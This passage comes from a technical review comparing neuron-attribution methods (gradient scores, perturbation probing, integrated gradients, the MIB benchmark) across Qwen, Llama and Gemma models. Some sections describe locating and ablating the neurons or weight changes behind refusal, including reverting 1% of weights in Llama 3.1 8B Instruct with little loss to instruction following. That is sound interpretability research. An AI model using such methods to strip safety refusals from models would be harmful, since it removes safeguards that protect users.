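- zeroing every neuron in those layers, to check that the layers matter for the prompt at all

The always-on neurons stay active in all three tests. If they matter as much as their scores suggest, zeroing them would make almost any community look insufficient and almost any layer look necessary, which would invalidate the second and third tests.

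One community has six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15. The four therefore could not produce the behaviour by themselves, but the six are sufficient only when the four are present.

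Shilov and colleagues also compared eight scoring rules in a smaller run of one million prompts. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer.

| Score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, most likely token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient, most likely token | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
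| Activation × gradient, margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Gradients clearly helped, since scores based only on activation did no better than shuffled communities. Standardising activations removes credit for steady activity by subtracting each neuron's average, but it slightly reduced coverage. Scoring by the margin between the top two tokens, which gives no credit to a neuron that raises both equally, did slightly worse still.

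Correcting for generic neurons may still be useful despite these results. Every run used the same always-on neurons, and the search for communities already corrected for how often each neuron appeared, so the comparison can't show which scores rank generic neurons highest. Coverage also doesn't measure specificity, because zeroing a community that passes the tests on one prompt might still damage unrelated prompts.

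### What a filter can discard

Every filter based on overlap risks removing neurons that cause the behaviour. If two legal exams depend on the same neurons for interpreting statutes, removing those neurons from the rankings leaves an incomplete explanation of how the model answers either exam. Onami and colleagues deleted 37% of the neurons in every list for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Leng and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, found that overlap between tasks' neurons correlates with generalisation from one task to another, so some of the shared neurons may be the most useful ones to know about.

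Some neurons also matter for more than one culture. Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons specific to one country by keeping those that scored well above their average across the 16 countries. Masking the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed on average by questions about Spain. A stricter filter might have removed the neurons the two countries share.

A filter can also miss shared neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues listed the neurons that ranked highest on questions about everyday life, then removed those that also ranked highest on questions about etiquette. Masking the remaining neurons still lowered accuracy on the etiquette questions. A neuron can matter to a task without ranking high enough to make its list, so low overlap between two lists doesn't prove that the tasks use different neurons.

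Ablating both the neurons that the filter kept and the ones it discarded would settle this. Suppose the filter keeps 80 neurons and discards 20 from each list for a legal exam. The table shows three possible results of ablating only the discarded 20, in points of accuracy lost.

| Legal exam | Another legal exam | Arithmetic and translation | What the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neurons that scored high but do little |
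| 25 | 20 | 1 | Neurons for legal reasoning |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | Generic neurons |

The filter worked as intended only in the last case. In NeuronLLM, Li and colleagues ablated both the kept and the discarded neurons, and ablating the discarded ones affected all four tasks, as in the last row. But the tasks were all multiple-choice, so the discarded neurons could be generic or just useful for that format.

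### A minimal test

A convincing test of a filtered ranking needs four things:

1. **The task itself.** The intact model should score well above guessing, and the results should separate wrong answers from invalid ones. Otherwise, a loss of formatting can look like a loss of knowledge.
2. **Unrelated tasks.** At least one should have a different answer format, and one should measure ordinary text prediction. Text prediction can't replace the other tasks, as the results for CGVST show.
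3. **Matched random neurons.** Each random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the set under test, preferably with activations of similar size. Several sets are necessary because results vary. Across ten random sets in Gemma 3 27B, Yamamoto and colleagues found a standard deviation of almost 10 points on QNLI.
4. **Held-out prompts.** Researchers should choose the neurons, the length of the list and the filter's thresholds on other data. New topics make a stronger test than new questions on the same topics.

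Both the kept and the discarded neurons should go through this test. Each prompt needs 23 runs: one for the intact model, one for each of the two lists, and one for each of the ten random sets per list. Five tasks of 200 prompts each therefore need 23,000 runs, which take less than four minutes at a hundred short runs per second.

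## Gradient scores against perturbation probing on six Qwen and Llama models

Liu and colleagues claim that gradient methods find generic neurons, based on a comparison that measures only the task itself. In Appendix G of their April 2026 paper, they rank the MLP neurons of four Qwen and two Llama models separately by perturbation probing (direct weight times change in activation), plain gradient, gradient times activation, and integrated gradients with 20 steps. They then ablate the top 10 or top 50 neurons from each ranking and measure the change in a single logit gap, the model's first-token preference for declining a request.

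The table compares perturbation probing with whichever gradient score lowered the gap most. A larger drop counts as a better result.

| Model | Best gradient score, 10 neurons | Perturbation probing, 10 neurons | Best gradient score, 50 neurons | Perturbation probing, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% (integrated) | +4.5% | −31.6% (plain) | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% (integrated) | −56.2% | −51.7% (plain) | −61.2% |
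| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% (integrated) | −26.4% | −63.0% (integrated) | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% (integrated) | −50.7% | −64.1% (integrated) | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.7% (plain) | +3.6% | −49.4% (integrated) | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2% (times activation) | −10.7% | −43.4% (integrated) | −30.2% |

### Recounting the results

With 10 neurons, perturbation probing leads on two of the six models, and its lead on Qwen2.5-14B is only 2.2 points. With 50 neurons, it leads only on Qwen3-4B. Integrated gradients leads on four models, and on Qwen3.5-2B all four scores are within 2.4 points of each other.

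Liu and colleagues conclude that the model family determines which method does better, with perturbation probing ahead on Qwen and gradients ahead on Llama. Their Llama results support this, since a gradient score leads in all four comparisons by 13 to 22 points. But the eight Qwen comparisons don't show an advantage for perturbation probing, because it and integrated gradients each lead in three, and the two on Qwen3.5-2B have no clear winner.

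Comparing perturbation probing with the best of three gradient scores slightly favors the gradient methods, because a researcher wouldn't know in advance which score to use. On Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the plain gradient is the best of the four methods with 10 neurons and the worst with 50. Perturbation probing beats integrated gradients alone on three models with 10 neurons, but still on only one with 50.

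Averages over each family show where the difference comes from. These are for 50 neurons, calculated from the published results.

| Score | Mean change, four Qwen models | Mean change, two Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −40.4% | −29.5% |
| Gradient times activation | −44.0% | −40.9% |
| Integrated gradients | −48.6% | −46.4% |
| Perturbation probing | −51.3% | −32.0% |

Integrated gradients does about as well on Llama as on Qwen, while perturbation probing does much worse on Llama. The main question is therefore why perturbation probing misses effective neurons in Llama. Ablating its top 200 neurons for a second behaviour, the response to false premises, also had less effect in Llama. It lowered the metric by 30% and 41% in the two Llama models, compared with 69–81% in the four Qwen models. Liu and colleagues didn't run the gradient scores on false premises, so we don't know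 whether those scores would have done better.

Perturbation probing may still be the practical choice for a very large model. Liu and colleagues estimate that it needs two GPUs for a 72-billion-parameter model, while integrated gradients would need eleven or more.

### Neurons that push the other way

Some of the rankings include neurons with the wrong sign, so ablating them raises the metric instead of lowering it. Ablating the plain gradient's top 10 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B raised the metric by 31.6%. In Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 10 from integrated gradients lowered the metric by 40.7%, but ablating the top 50 lowered it by only 37.5%, so ablating the other 40 neurons partly undid the effect.

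Liu and colleagues say that perturbation probing avoids this problem because its signed score separates neurons that push in opposite directions. But its ranking ignores the sign, and ablating its top 10 neurons also raised the metric slightly in Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Sorting gradient times activation from the most positive score down, as Yao and colleagues did with their gradient score, might have kept many of the opposing neurons out of the top ranks. Some of the differences between methods could therefore come from how their rankings handle signs.

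### How reliable are the margins?

The results table has no confidence intervals, and other results in the paper suggest they could be wide. Perturbation probing has its largest advantage on Qwen3-4B with 10 neurons, where ablating its top-ranked neurons lowers the metric by 56.2%. On the 200 new prompts described earlier, the same test lowered the metric by only 1.8%. The gradient rankings might also have done worse on those prompts, but Liu and colleagues did not test them there. The result for 50 neurons is much more consistent, at 61.2% in the comparison and 56.6% on the new prompts.

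For the top 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the paper gives drops of 33.7%, 39% and 47% in different experiments. The 47% figure seems to come from a version of the metric that uses the largest logit in each set of answer tokens instead of the average. It is close to the 49.4% for integrated gradients, so how far gradient scores lead on this model may depend partly on how the drop is measured.

With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B was about ±3.8 points. The method's standard validation uses only 16 prompts, which would widen the interval to roughly ±13 points if the results varied by a similar amount. The margins between methods at 50 neurons range from 2.4 to 15.7 points. Testing both methods on the same prompts cancels some of the variation, so the margins may be more certain than these intervals suggest, but a lead of 2 or 6 points is weak evidence.

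The choice of prompts can also change which units a method selects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated a gradient-based search for important connections on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting sets was 0.56, and the sets varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 Small had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Attribution patching's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

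Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a result stable. Perturbation probing exceeds this on Qwen3-4B, where two random halves of the prompts gave lists with 47 of 50 neurons in common, an index of 0.89. Liu and colleagues report no similar check for the gradient rankings or for Llama. A stable list doesn't guarantee a stable effect, as the two results for the top 10 neurons show. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also treats the two as separate. Its method, CEAP, selected connections at least as consistently as EAP-IG did, but the connections each method selected reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

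### Nothing here measures generic importance

Liu and colleagues did not test the selected neurons on any other task, so their description of the gradient-ranked neurons as "generically important" is an interpretation. As with neurons A and B, a performance drop on one task isn't enough to distinguish a generically important neuron from a task-specific one.

Liu and colleagues zero the selected neurons, so a gradient ranking could even score best on this test by including generic neurons, as in the four-neuron example.

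The paper comes closest to a test across tasks in an experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a small model outside the six. Perturbation probing's lists for false premises, tool use and code overlapped by 22%, with seven neurons on all three lists. Ablating all 26 shared neurons had no effect on any of the three behaviours, so these neurons were not generically important. The experiment had no gradient rankings for comparison, and it didn't test whether ablating one behaviour's full list damages the others.

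Without attribution patching as a control, the results also can't separate the effect of contrasting two prompts from the effect of counting only direct paths.

The comparison covers only one behaviour and two model families, so there is little evidence even for the claim about families. If each model were equally likely to favour either method, the two Llama models would agree half the time by chance. The large margins make chance a less likely explanation, but two models are too few to represent a family. The comparison also omits Gemma, which Liu and colleagues studied elsewhere in the paper.

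### The FFN/Skip ratio

One possible explanation for the differences is how much of the metric the last MLP block writes. Liu and colleagues measure this with the *FFN/Skip ratio*:

$$\text{FFN/Skip} = \frac{|d\cdot f|}{|d\cdot h|}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the last layer, $f$ is the output of that layer's MLP block, and $d$ is the direction that represents the metric. If the incoming stream contributes 8 to the metric and the block adds 4, the ratio is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the block subtracts 4, because the formula ignores signs.

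One might expect a high ratio to favour perturbation probing, since no later layer can change what the last block writes. The table lists the models from the lowest ratio to the highest. A positive lead means perturbation probing lowered the metric more than the best gradient score did.

| Model | FFN/Skip | Perturbation probing's lead, 10 neurons | Perturbation probing's lead, 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
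| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | +2.2 points | −6.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | −6.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | −14.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | +15.5 points | +9.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | −22.3 points | −15.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | −5.1 points | −6.1 points |

The correlation between the ratio and perturbation probing's lead is −0.05 with 10 neurons and 0.02 with 50. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B have nearly the same ratio but opposite results. When Liu and colleagues compare model families, they also conclude that the ratio predicts how far ablation lowers the metric but not which method wins. Their data don't support their statement elsewhere in the paper that a higher ratio went with a larger advantage for perturbation probing.

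The ratio also seems to predict the size of the drop less well in these models. Liu and colleagues report that, across 13 models, it explains 81% of the variation in how far ablation lowers this metric. Among the six models here, it explains about 11% of the variation in perturbation probing's results at 50 neurons. The larger group includes a Gemma model in which ablation had no effect, and extreme cases like that can strengthen a correlation considerably.

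The ratios are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B has a ratio of 0.36 in the results table but 0.22 in the accompanying text. Using 0.22 leaves both correlations below 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B has a ratio of 1.06 in the same table and 6.10 in another. The formula counts only the MLP block, but the discussion describes a ratio that also includes attention and says that an MLP-only version predicts less well. The paper also gives the number of models compared as five in some places and six in others. These inconsistencies don't change the recount, but they make fine distinctions based on the ratio hard to trust.

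### The training recipe

Liu and colleagues suggest that which method does better depends on the training recipe, or how a developer trains a base model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B allow a limited check of this, because the paper assigns them to the same generation of training. With 10 neurons, integrated gradients does better on the 7B model and perturbation probing does better on the 14B model. With 50 neurons, integrated gradients does better by 6.1 points on both models.

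The disagreement at 10 neurons counts only slightly against the explanation, because the margin on the 14B model is 2.2 points. The agreement at 50 neurons supports it only weakly, because the other two Qwen generations have one model each. Models from different generations and families also differ in size, architecture and original training data, any of which could affect the results.

If the training recipe matters, it may work mainly through attention. When Liu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, all the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none overlapped with the 50 neurons they had selected. Training could still have altered what attention passes to those neurons, and so how their activations respond to a prompt. A direct test would be to train the same base model with two recipes and repeat the comparison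 on both versions.

### Curvature

Differences in curvature between models could also affect the results. Integrated gradients beats perturbation probing on Qwen2.5 7B at both 10 and 50 neurons, even though gradients might be expected to do badly on that model because it was the least linear of seven in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

Curvature may instead help explain why the gradient scores differ from one another, though it doesn't explain why perturbation probing does worse on Llama. With 50 neurons, averaging along a path improves on gradient times activation by 16.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest improvement in any of the six models. The improvement is only 1.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which looked nearly linear in the same experiments. But it is 9.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, which also looked nearly linear, so curvature accounts for at most part of the differences among gradient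 scores.

### Effects through later layers

A more promising explanation is that neurons in Llama act more through later layers, an indirect effect that perturbation probing ignores. Suppose a neuron's activation changes by 4 between two prompts, its direct weight is 0.02, and later layers add another 0.10 per unit. Its total effect is 0.48, but its perturbation score is only 0.08. A second neuron with the same change in activation, a direct weight of 0.05 and no indirect effect scores 0.20 and ranks higher. Ordinary gradients include both direct and indirect effects, so they would rank the two neurons correctly.

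Some of Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, top neurons in different layers interacted far more strongly than in Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the top 200 neurons produced a shift 22% larger than the one predicted from direct weights, compared with 6% larger in Qwen3-4B.

This evidence is indirect, because a neuron can act entirely through later layers without interacting with any other neuron. Liu and colleagues also measured interactions in 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. In both models, the summed interactions on each prompt correlated at only about 0.2 with the error in the single-neuron prediction. Drawing on separate work, they attribute the stronger interactions in Llama-3.1-8B to attention carrying signals between MLP layers. All these tests used neurons that perturbation probing had already ranked highly, while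 the explanation concerns neurons it missed.

Indirect routes exist in Llama. *ADAG* (2026) measured each neuron's contribution to the next token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 web documents. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token position. A direct-path score would miss such a neuron, as it would the subject-noun neurons in Pythia-1b. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that project a component's output straight onto the vocabulary, because the projection captures only a side effect when the component works mainly through other components.

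But the explanation requires indirect effects to be stronger in Llama than in Qwen, and work on whole layers shows little sign of that. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems and ran further analyses on Qwen 3 models. They conclude that in both families, layers in the second half have little influence on the layers after them, while earlier layers have much more. A direct-path score should therefore miss some important early neurons in Qwen too. The families could still differ for this behaviour, because the task was different and skipping a layer is a much cruder intervention than ablating 50 neurons.

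The explanation would be easy to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) isolates direct effects by blocking the gradient wherever it would pass through another component. Researchers could run attribution patching on all six models with and without this block, using the same prompt pairs, and then ablate the top neurons from each ranking. If indirect paths explain the difference between families, the unblocked version should do better on Llama, and the two versions should perform similarly on Qwen. If the two versions perform similarly on Llama and both fall short of integrated gradients, the reference value or curvature would be a more likely cause.

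## Other comparisons of attribution methods across models

Liu and colleagues concluded from six Qwen and Llama models that the model family determines which attribution method does better. In wider comparisons, the best method also varies from model to model, but not by family. These wider comparisons are only indirect evidence about the Qwen and Llama result, because none includes perturbation probing and most score units other than neurons.

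### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that tests every method on the same models, prompts and counterfactuals. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, the two sets of ARC science questions, and simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour.

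In the main contest, a method scores every *edge*, or connection between two components, where a component is an attention head or a whole MLP block. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges as a circuit $C$, gives all the other edges their values from the counterfactual prompt, and measures how much of the task metric survives:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the metric for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when every edge has its counterfactual value. If these are 3 and −3, a circuit with a metric of 1.5 has a faithfulness $f$ of 0.75.

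Because the best method at one circuit size may not be the best at another, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They summarise the results in two ways, where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\quad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk$$

A high CPR means that the method finds edges that support the right answer. A low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model, so a circuit that prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does also gets a worse CMD. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

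The table shows the mean CMD for each model, calculated from the published results. Of the two versions of integrated gradients, EAP-IG varies the token vectors along the path, while the other varies the activations inside the model.

| Model | Task sets | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Integrated gradients on activations | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
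| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | not run |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. Its lead over attribution patching is small, with four wins, three losses and four ties across 11 combinations of model and task. EAP-IG's averaging along a path helps most in Qwen and makes results worse in Llama.

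The benchmark results don't establish that model family causes this difference, because each family has only one model, the Llama model is 16 times the size of the Qwen model, and the models do different sets of tasks. All four do indirect object identification, where attribution patching has a CMD of 0.15 in Qwen and 0.01–0.06 in the others. EAP-IG lowers Qwen's CMD to 0.02. Curvature could explain this, since Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B was the least linear of their seven models. But on the multiple-choice questions, EAP-IG is slightly worse than attribution patching in the same Qwen model.

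Surprisingly, exact patching finds far worse circuits in Qwen than attribution patching does, even though it measures the effect of replacing each edge, which attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they knew which edges a method should find. On that model, exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while attribution patching had 0.73.

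They suggest two reasons. Exact patching takes so long that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing thousands together. The second reason also applies to attribution patching, so it can't explain the whole difference. A small sample would normally push the AUROC toward 0.5 rather than below it, so something else may have gone wrong in the model with the known circuit.

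The choice of reference value mattered more than the choice of gradient. Using average activations instead of counterfactual ones in attribution patching raised the mean CMD over the 11 combinations from 0.08 to 0.19. Switching from attribution patching to either form of integrated gradients changed the mean CMD by no more than 0.02.

### Later results on the benchmark

Arora and colleagues ran RelP, the method with an altered backward pass, on the benchmark's five Llama task sets. Its mean CMD is 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching's, although they call RelP the best-performing attribution method there. They also reported only the best of several RelP variants. RelP does better than attribution patching on the harder ARC questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11). These results give little reason to prefer RelP for edges, whatever its advantage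 for neurons.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take a different approach and learn the scores by training. Every unit $n$ starts with a score $s_n$ of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget $k$ and turns the scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$:

$$\alpha_n=\sigma(s_n+c_k),\qquad \sum_n \alpha_n=k$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $c_k$ is a constant chosen to make the sum come out right. The model then runs with each unit's activation mixed with its counterfactual value:

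$$a_n \;\rightarrow\; \alpha_n a_n+(1-\alpha_n)\,a'_n$$

A backward pass adjusts the scores to raise the task metric, and the process repeats with a new budget. The model's weights never change. Since the budget varies, the scores must rank the units in an order that works at every circuit size.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. While all scores are zero, every unit has the same mask value, $k/N$ for $N$ units, so the model is partway along a straight path between the two prompts. Averaging the first update over all budgets $k$ therefore gives the integrated-gradients score. Later updates, unlike integrated gradients, can account for which other units are already in the circuit.

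Matryoshka attribution leads the benchmark's public leaderboard with a mean CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. In their own experiments, Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared it with eight baselines, including gradient times the activation difference, integrated gradients, exact patching and two older mask-learning methods. Its CPR was significantly higher than that of every baseline, for both edges and whole components.

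However, a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The two formulas imply that the circuits' mean CMD is at least 4.6, far worse than that of random circuits, so they reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. The method's training also optimises the logit difference that CPR measures, which gives it an advantage over scores that don't.

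Arora, Acharya and colleagues discuss two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, and its area is measured on a linear scale of circuit size, so large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits that contain more than half of the units. They propose an additional measure, *compactness*, which is the share of prompt pairs on which a circuit still favors the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count much more. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution scores higher than integrated gradients for some types of unit and slightly lower for others. Choosing small budgets more often during training raises its score above that of integrated gradients but lowers its CPR somewhat.

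They also added individual MLP neurons to the benchmark, but only for Llama 3.1 8B. Matryoshka attribution again had the highest CPR. Results for larger components suggest that the choice of method matters especially for MLPs. Matryoshka attribution ranked attention heads much as the weaker gradient methods did, but it ranked MLP blocks differently. The stronger baselines, including exact patching, mostly agreed with Matryoshka attribution.

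Another experiment comes closer to testing specificity. Arora, Acharya and colleagues adapted the method to find the weight changes behind refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then returned 1% of the weights to their values in the base model. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When they instead selected the 1% with a gradient method, a version of integrated gradients with randomly sampled points, the score fell to 47.5, even though this removed fewer refusals. The gradient method therefore seems to have selected many weights that the model uses for other things. Both methods used the same training signal, so the difference comes from how each method turns that signal into scores.

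### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

The clearest comparison of methods for neurons is still the subject-verb agreement experiment by Arora and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", with 300 prompt pairs for scoring neurons and 40 for testing them. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP to reproduce the behaviour as well.

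RelP's advantage holds with either a counterfactual or a zero reference, and it also held when Arora and colleagues used zero ablation in the test. But all of these results are for one model and one kind of grammar. Arora and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where activations before the output projection still gave much smaller circuits than activations after it. That part compared types of unit, so it didn't test whether RelP beats integrated gradients in Gemma.

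The result shows that about 100 neurons carry most of the information about singular and plural, not that the model could work with only those 100. The main test holds every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, so a generic neuron with a steady activation still has its usual effect without counting toward the circuit.

The highest-scoring neurons for this sentence pattern fall into two groups. Those at the last token, where the model predicts the verb, are mostly in the last few layers and have integrated-gradients scores of up to 0.52. Those at the subject noun are mostly in the middle layers, with scores of up to 0.15, and a direct-path score such as perturbation probing would miss them. Some of the neurons also respond to plural nouns in several languages, which suggests a role beyond English agreement, but Arora and colleagues did not test this by ablating them on other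 tasks.

### An audit of generic importance

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether attribution scores find generically important units in three Llama models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Its metric was how well a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text.

Their unit is a row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in the matrix's output. They rank the rows of the attention and MLP blocks together. In Llama 3.1 8B, two-thirds of these rows are neurons' reading vectors, $g_n$ and $u_n$. Zeroing either of a neuron's reading vectors sets its activation to zero, so this is a true neuron ablation. The remaining rows belong to attention or to the MLP's output projection.

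The audit compares two gradient methods: integrated gradients with 16 steps from a zero reference, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older technique behind RelP. It also includes a combined ranking, which averages each row's ranks from those two methods, and four rankings that use no gradients. Eswar and colleagues scored the rows on 128 passages, then zeroed either the least or the most important rows and measured perplexity on 256 new passages. The table shows perplexity after zeroing the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, which should stay low if the ranking is good.

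| Model | Random | Average activation | LRP | Integrated gradients | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 548,318 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 101,662 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 762,286 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 million | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.2 billion | 188 million | 514 | 135 | 141 |

Gradient methods are much better at finding rows that can be removed with little harm to the model. LRP does better than integrated gradients in the two smaller Llama models and worse in the other three, so the ranking changes within the Llama family. The ranking also depends on how many rows are removed. In Llama 3.2 3B, integrated gradients does better up to 20%, with a perplexity of 65.5 against 261 for LRP, but worse at 25% and 30%.

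Even the best rankings leave the models badly damaged at this level. The intact Llama 3.2 1B has a perplexity of 16.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, mean accuracy on eight benchmarks falls from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients, 29% with LRP, and 32% when random rows are zeroed. LRP therefore has much lower perplexity but no better accuracy than random removal. At 10%, the two gradient methods differ more clearly. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy stays above 50% with integrated gradients and the combined ranking but is only 8.6% with LRP.

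Results for the most important rows are harder to compare. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the top 5% raises perplexity to 387,000 with LRP, 260,000 with integrated gradients and 298,000 with average activation. All three methods identify rows that the model needs, but zeroing them leaves the model worse than one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Eswar and colleagues nevertheless summarise each method by subtracting the perplexity for the least important rows from the perplexity for the most important ones. The larger number dominates this difference, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between LRP and integrated gradients.

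Their control for depth is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the number of rows that each method removes from each layer but chose the rows within the layer at random. Perplexity was 459 with LRP's layer counts and 1,301 with those of integrated gradients, compared with 762,286 for fully random rows. Most of the improvement over random removal therefore comes from how many rows are removed from each layer. Integrated gradients' choice of rows within layers lowers perplexity further, from 1,301 to 98. LRP does worse than its own control, with a perplexity of 830 compared with 459, so its choice of rows within layers doesn't seem to have helped.

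The audit also shows that a stable ranking can be inaccurate. When Eswar and colleagues scored rows on 8 passages instead of 128, the ranking by average activation hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for LRP. Yet average activation was far worse than LRP at finding dispensable rows. A ranking can be highly reproducible because it measures steady activity, whether or not the model depends on that activity.

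These results show that gradient scores can find generically important units when the metric is general text prediction and the reference is zero. They don't show whether gradients do this better or worse than interventions, because the comparison included no intervention scores. The second half of the audit studies one behaviour by contrasting two kinds of prompt. There too, the better gradient method depended on the model.

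### Gradients and ablation in small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares gradients with ablation in transformers small enough to test every component. Each has four layers, with 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks in total. Ye trained separate models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. The gradient score is the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights. The ablation score is the accuracy lost by replacing the component's output with its average.

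Across training runs, the mean rank correlation between the two scores was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Correlations for individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the disagreement. Gradients tended to rank heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue components with little causal importance, but another of Ye's experiments suggests otherwise. In the sorting models, ablating one of these supposedly overvalued components lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the whole group with a single component. About 35 heads met the criterion across ten models, or 3.5 per model,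 so adding up the individual effects would predict a loss of roughly 11 points. The actual loss was about four times that.

The effect is still large, and it changes how to interpret the correlation. The components can compensate for one another, so ablating one at a time makes each look dispensable. When Ye ablated the two most overvalued components together in the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with only 13.9 for the two most undervalued. In that test, the gradient ranking was correct about which pair mattered more.

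Ye's study has only limited relevance to the methods in this field. A weight gradient includes neither the component's activation nor a reference value, so unlike gradient times activation, it does not estimate the effect of ablation. Ye also scored heads and whole blocks rather than neurons.

### The designs compared

| Comparison | Unit scored | Reference value | Metric | Models | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
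| Mueller and colleagues | Edges, whole components | Mostly counterfactual | CPR and CMD, from logit differences | GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | EAP-IG on average, attribution patching in Llama |
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | MLP neurons at each token | Counterfactual or zero | Share of the logit difference kept or lost | Llama 3.1 8B | RelP over integrated gradients |
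| Eswar and colleagues | Weight rows | Zero | Perplexity | Three Llama models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B | Combined ranking in four of five |
| Ye | Heads and MLP blocks | None for gradients, average or zero for ablation | Accuracy | Four-layer transformers | No contest, only a correlation |
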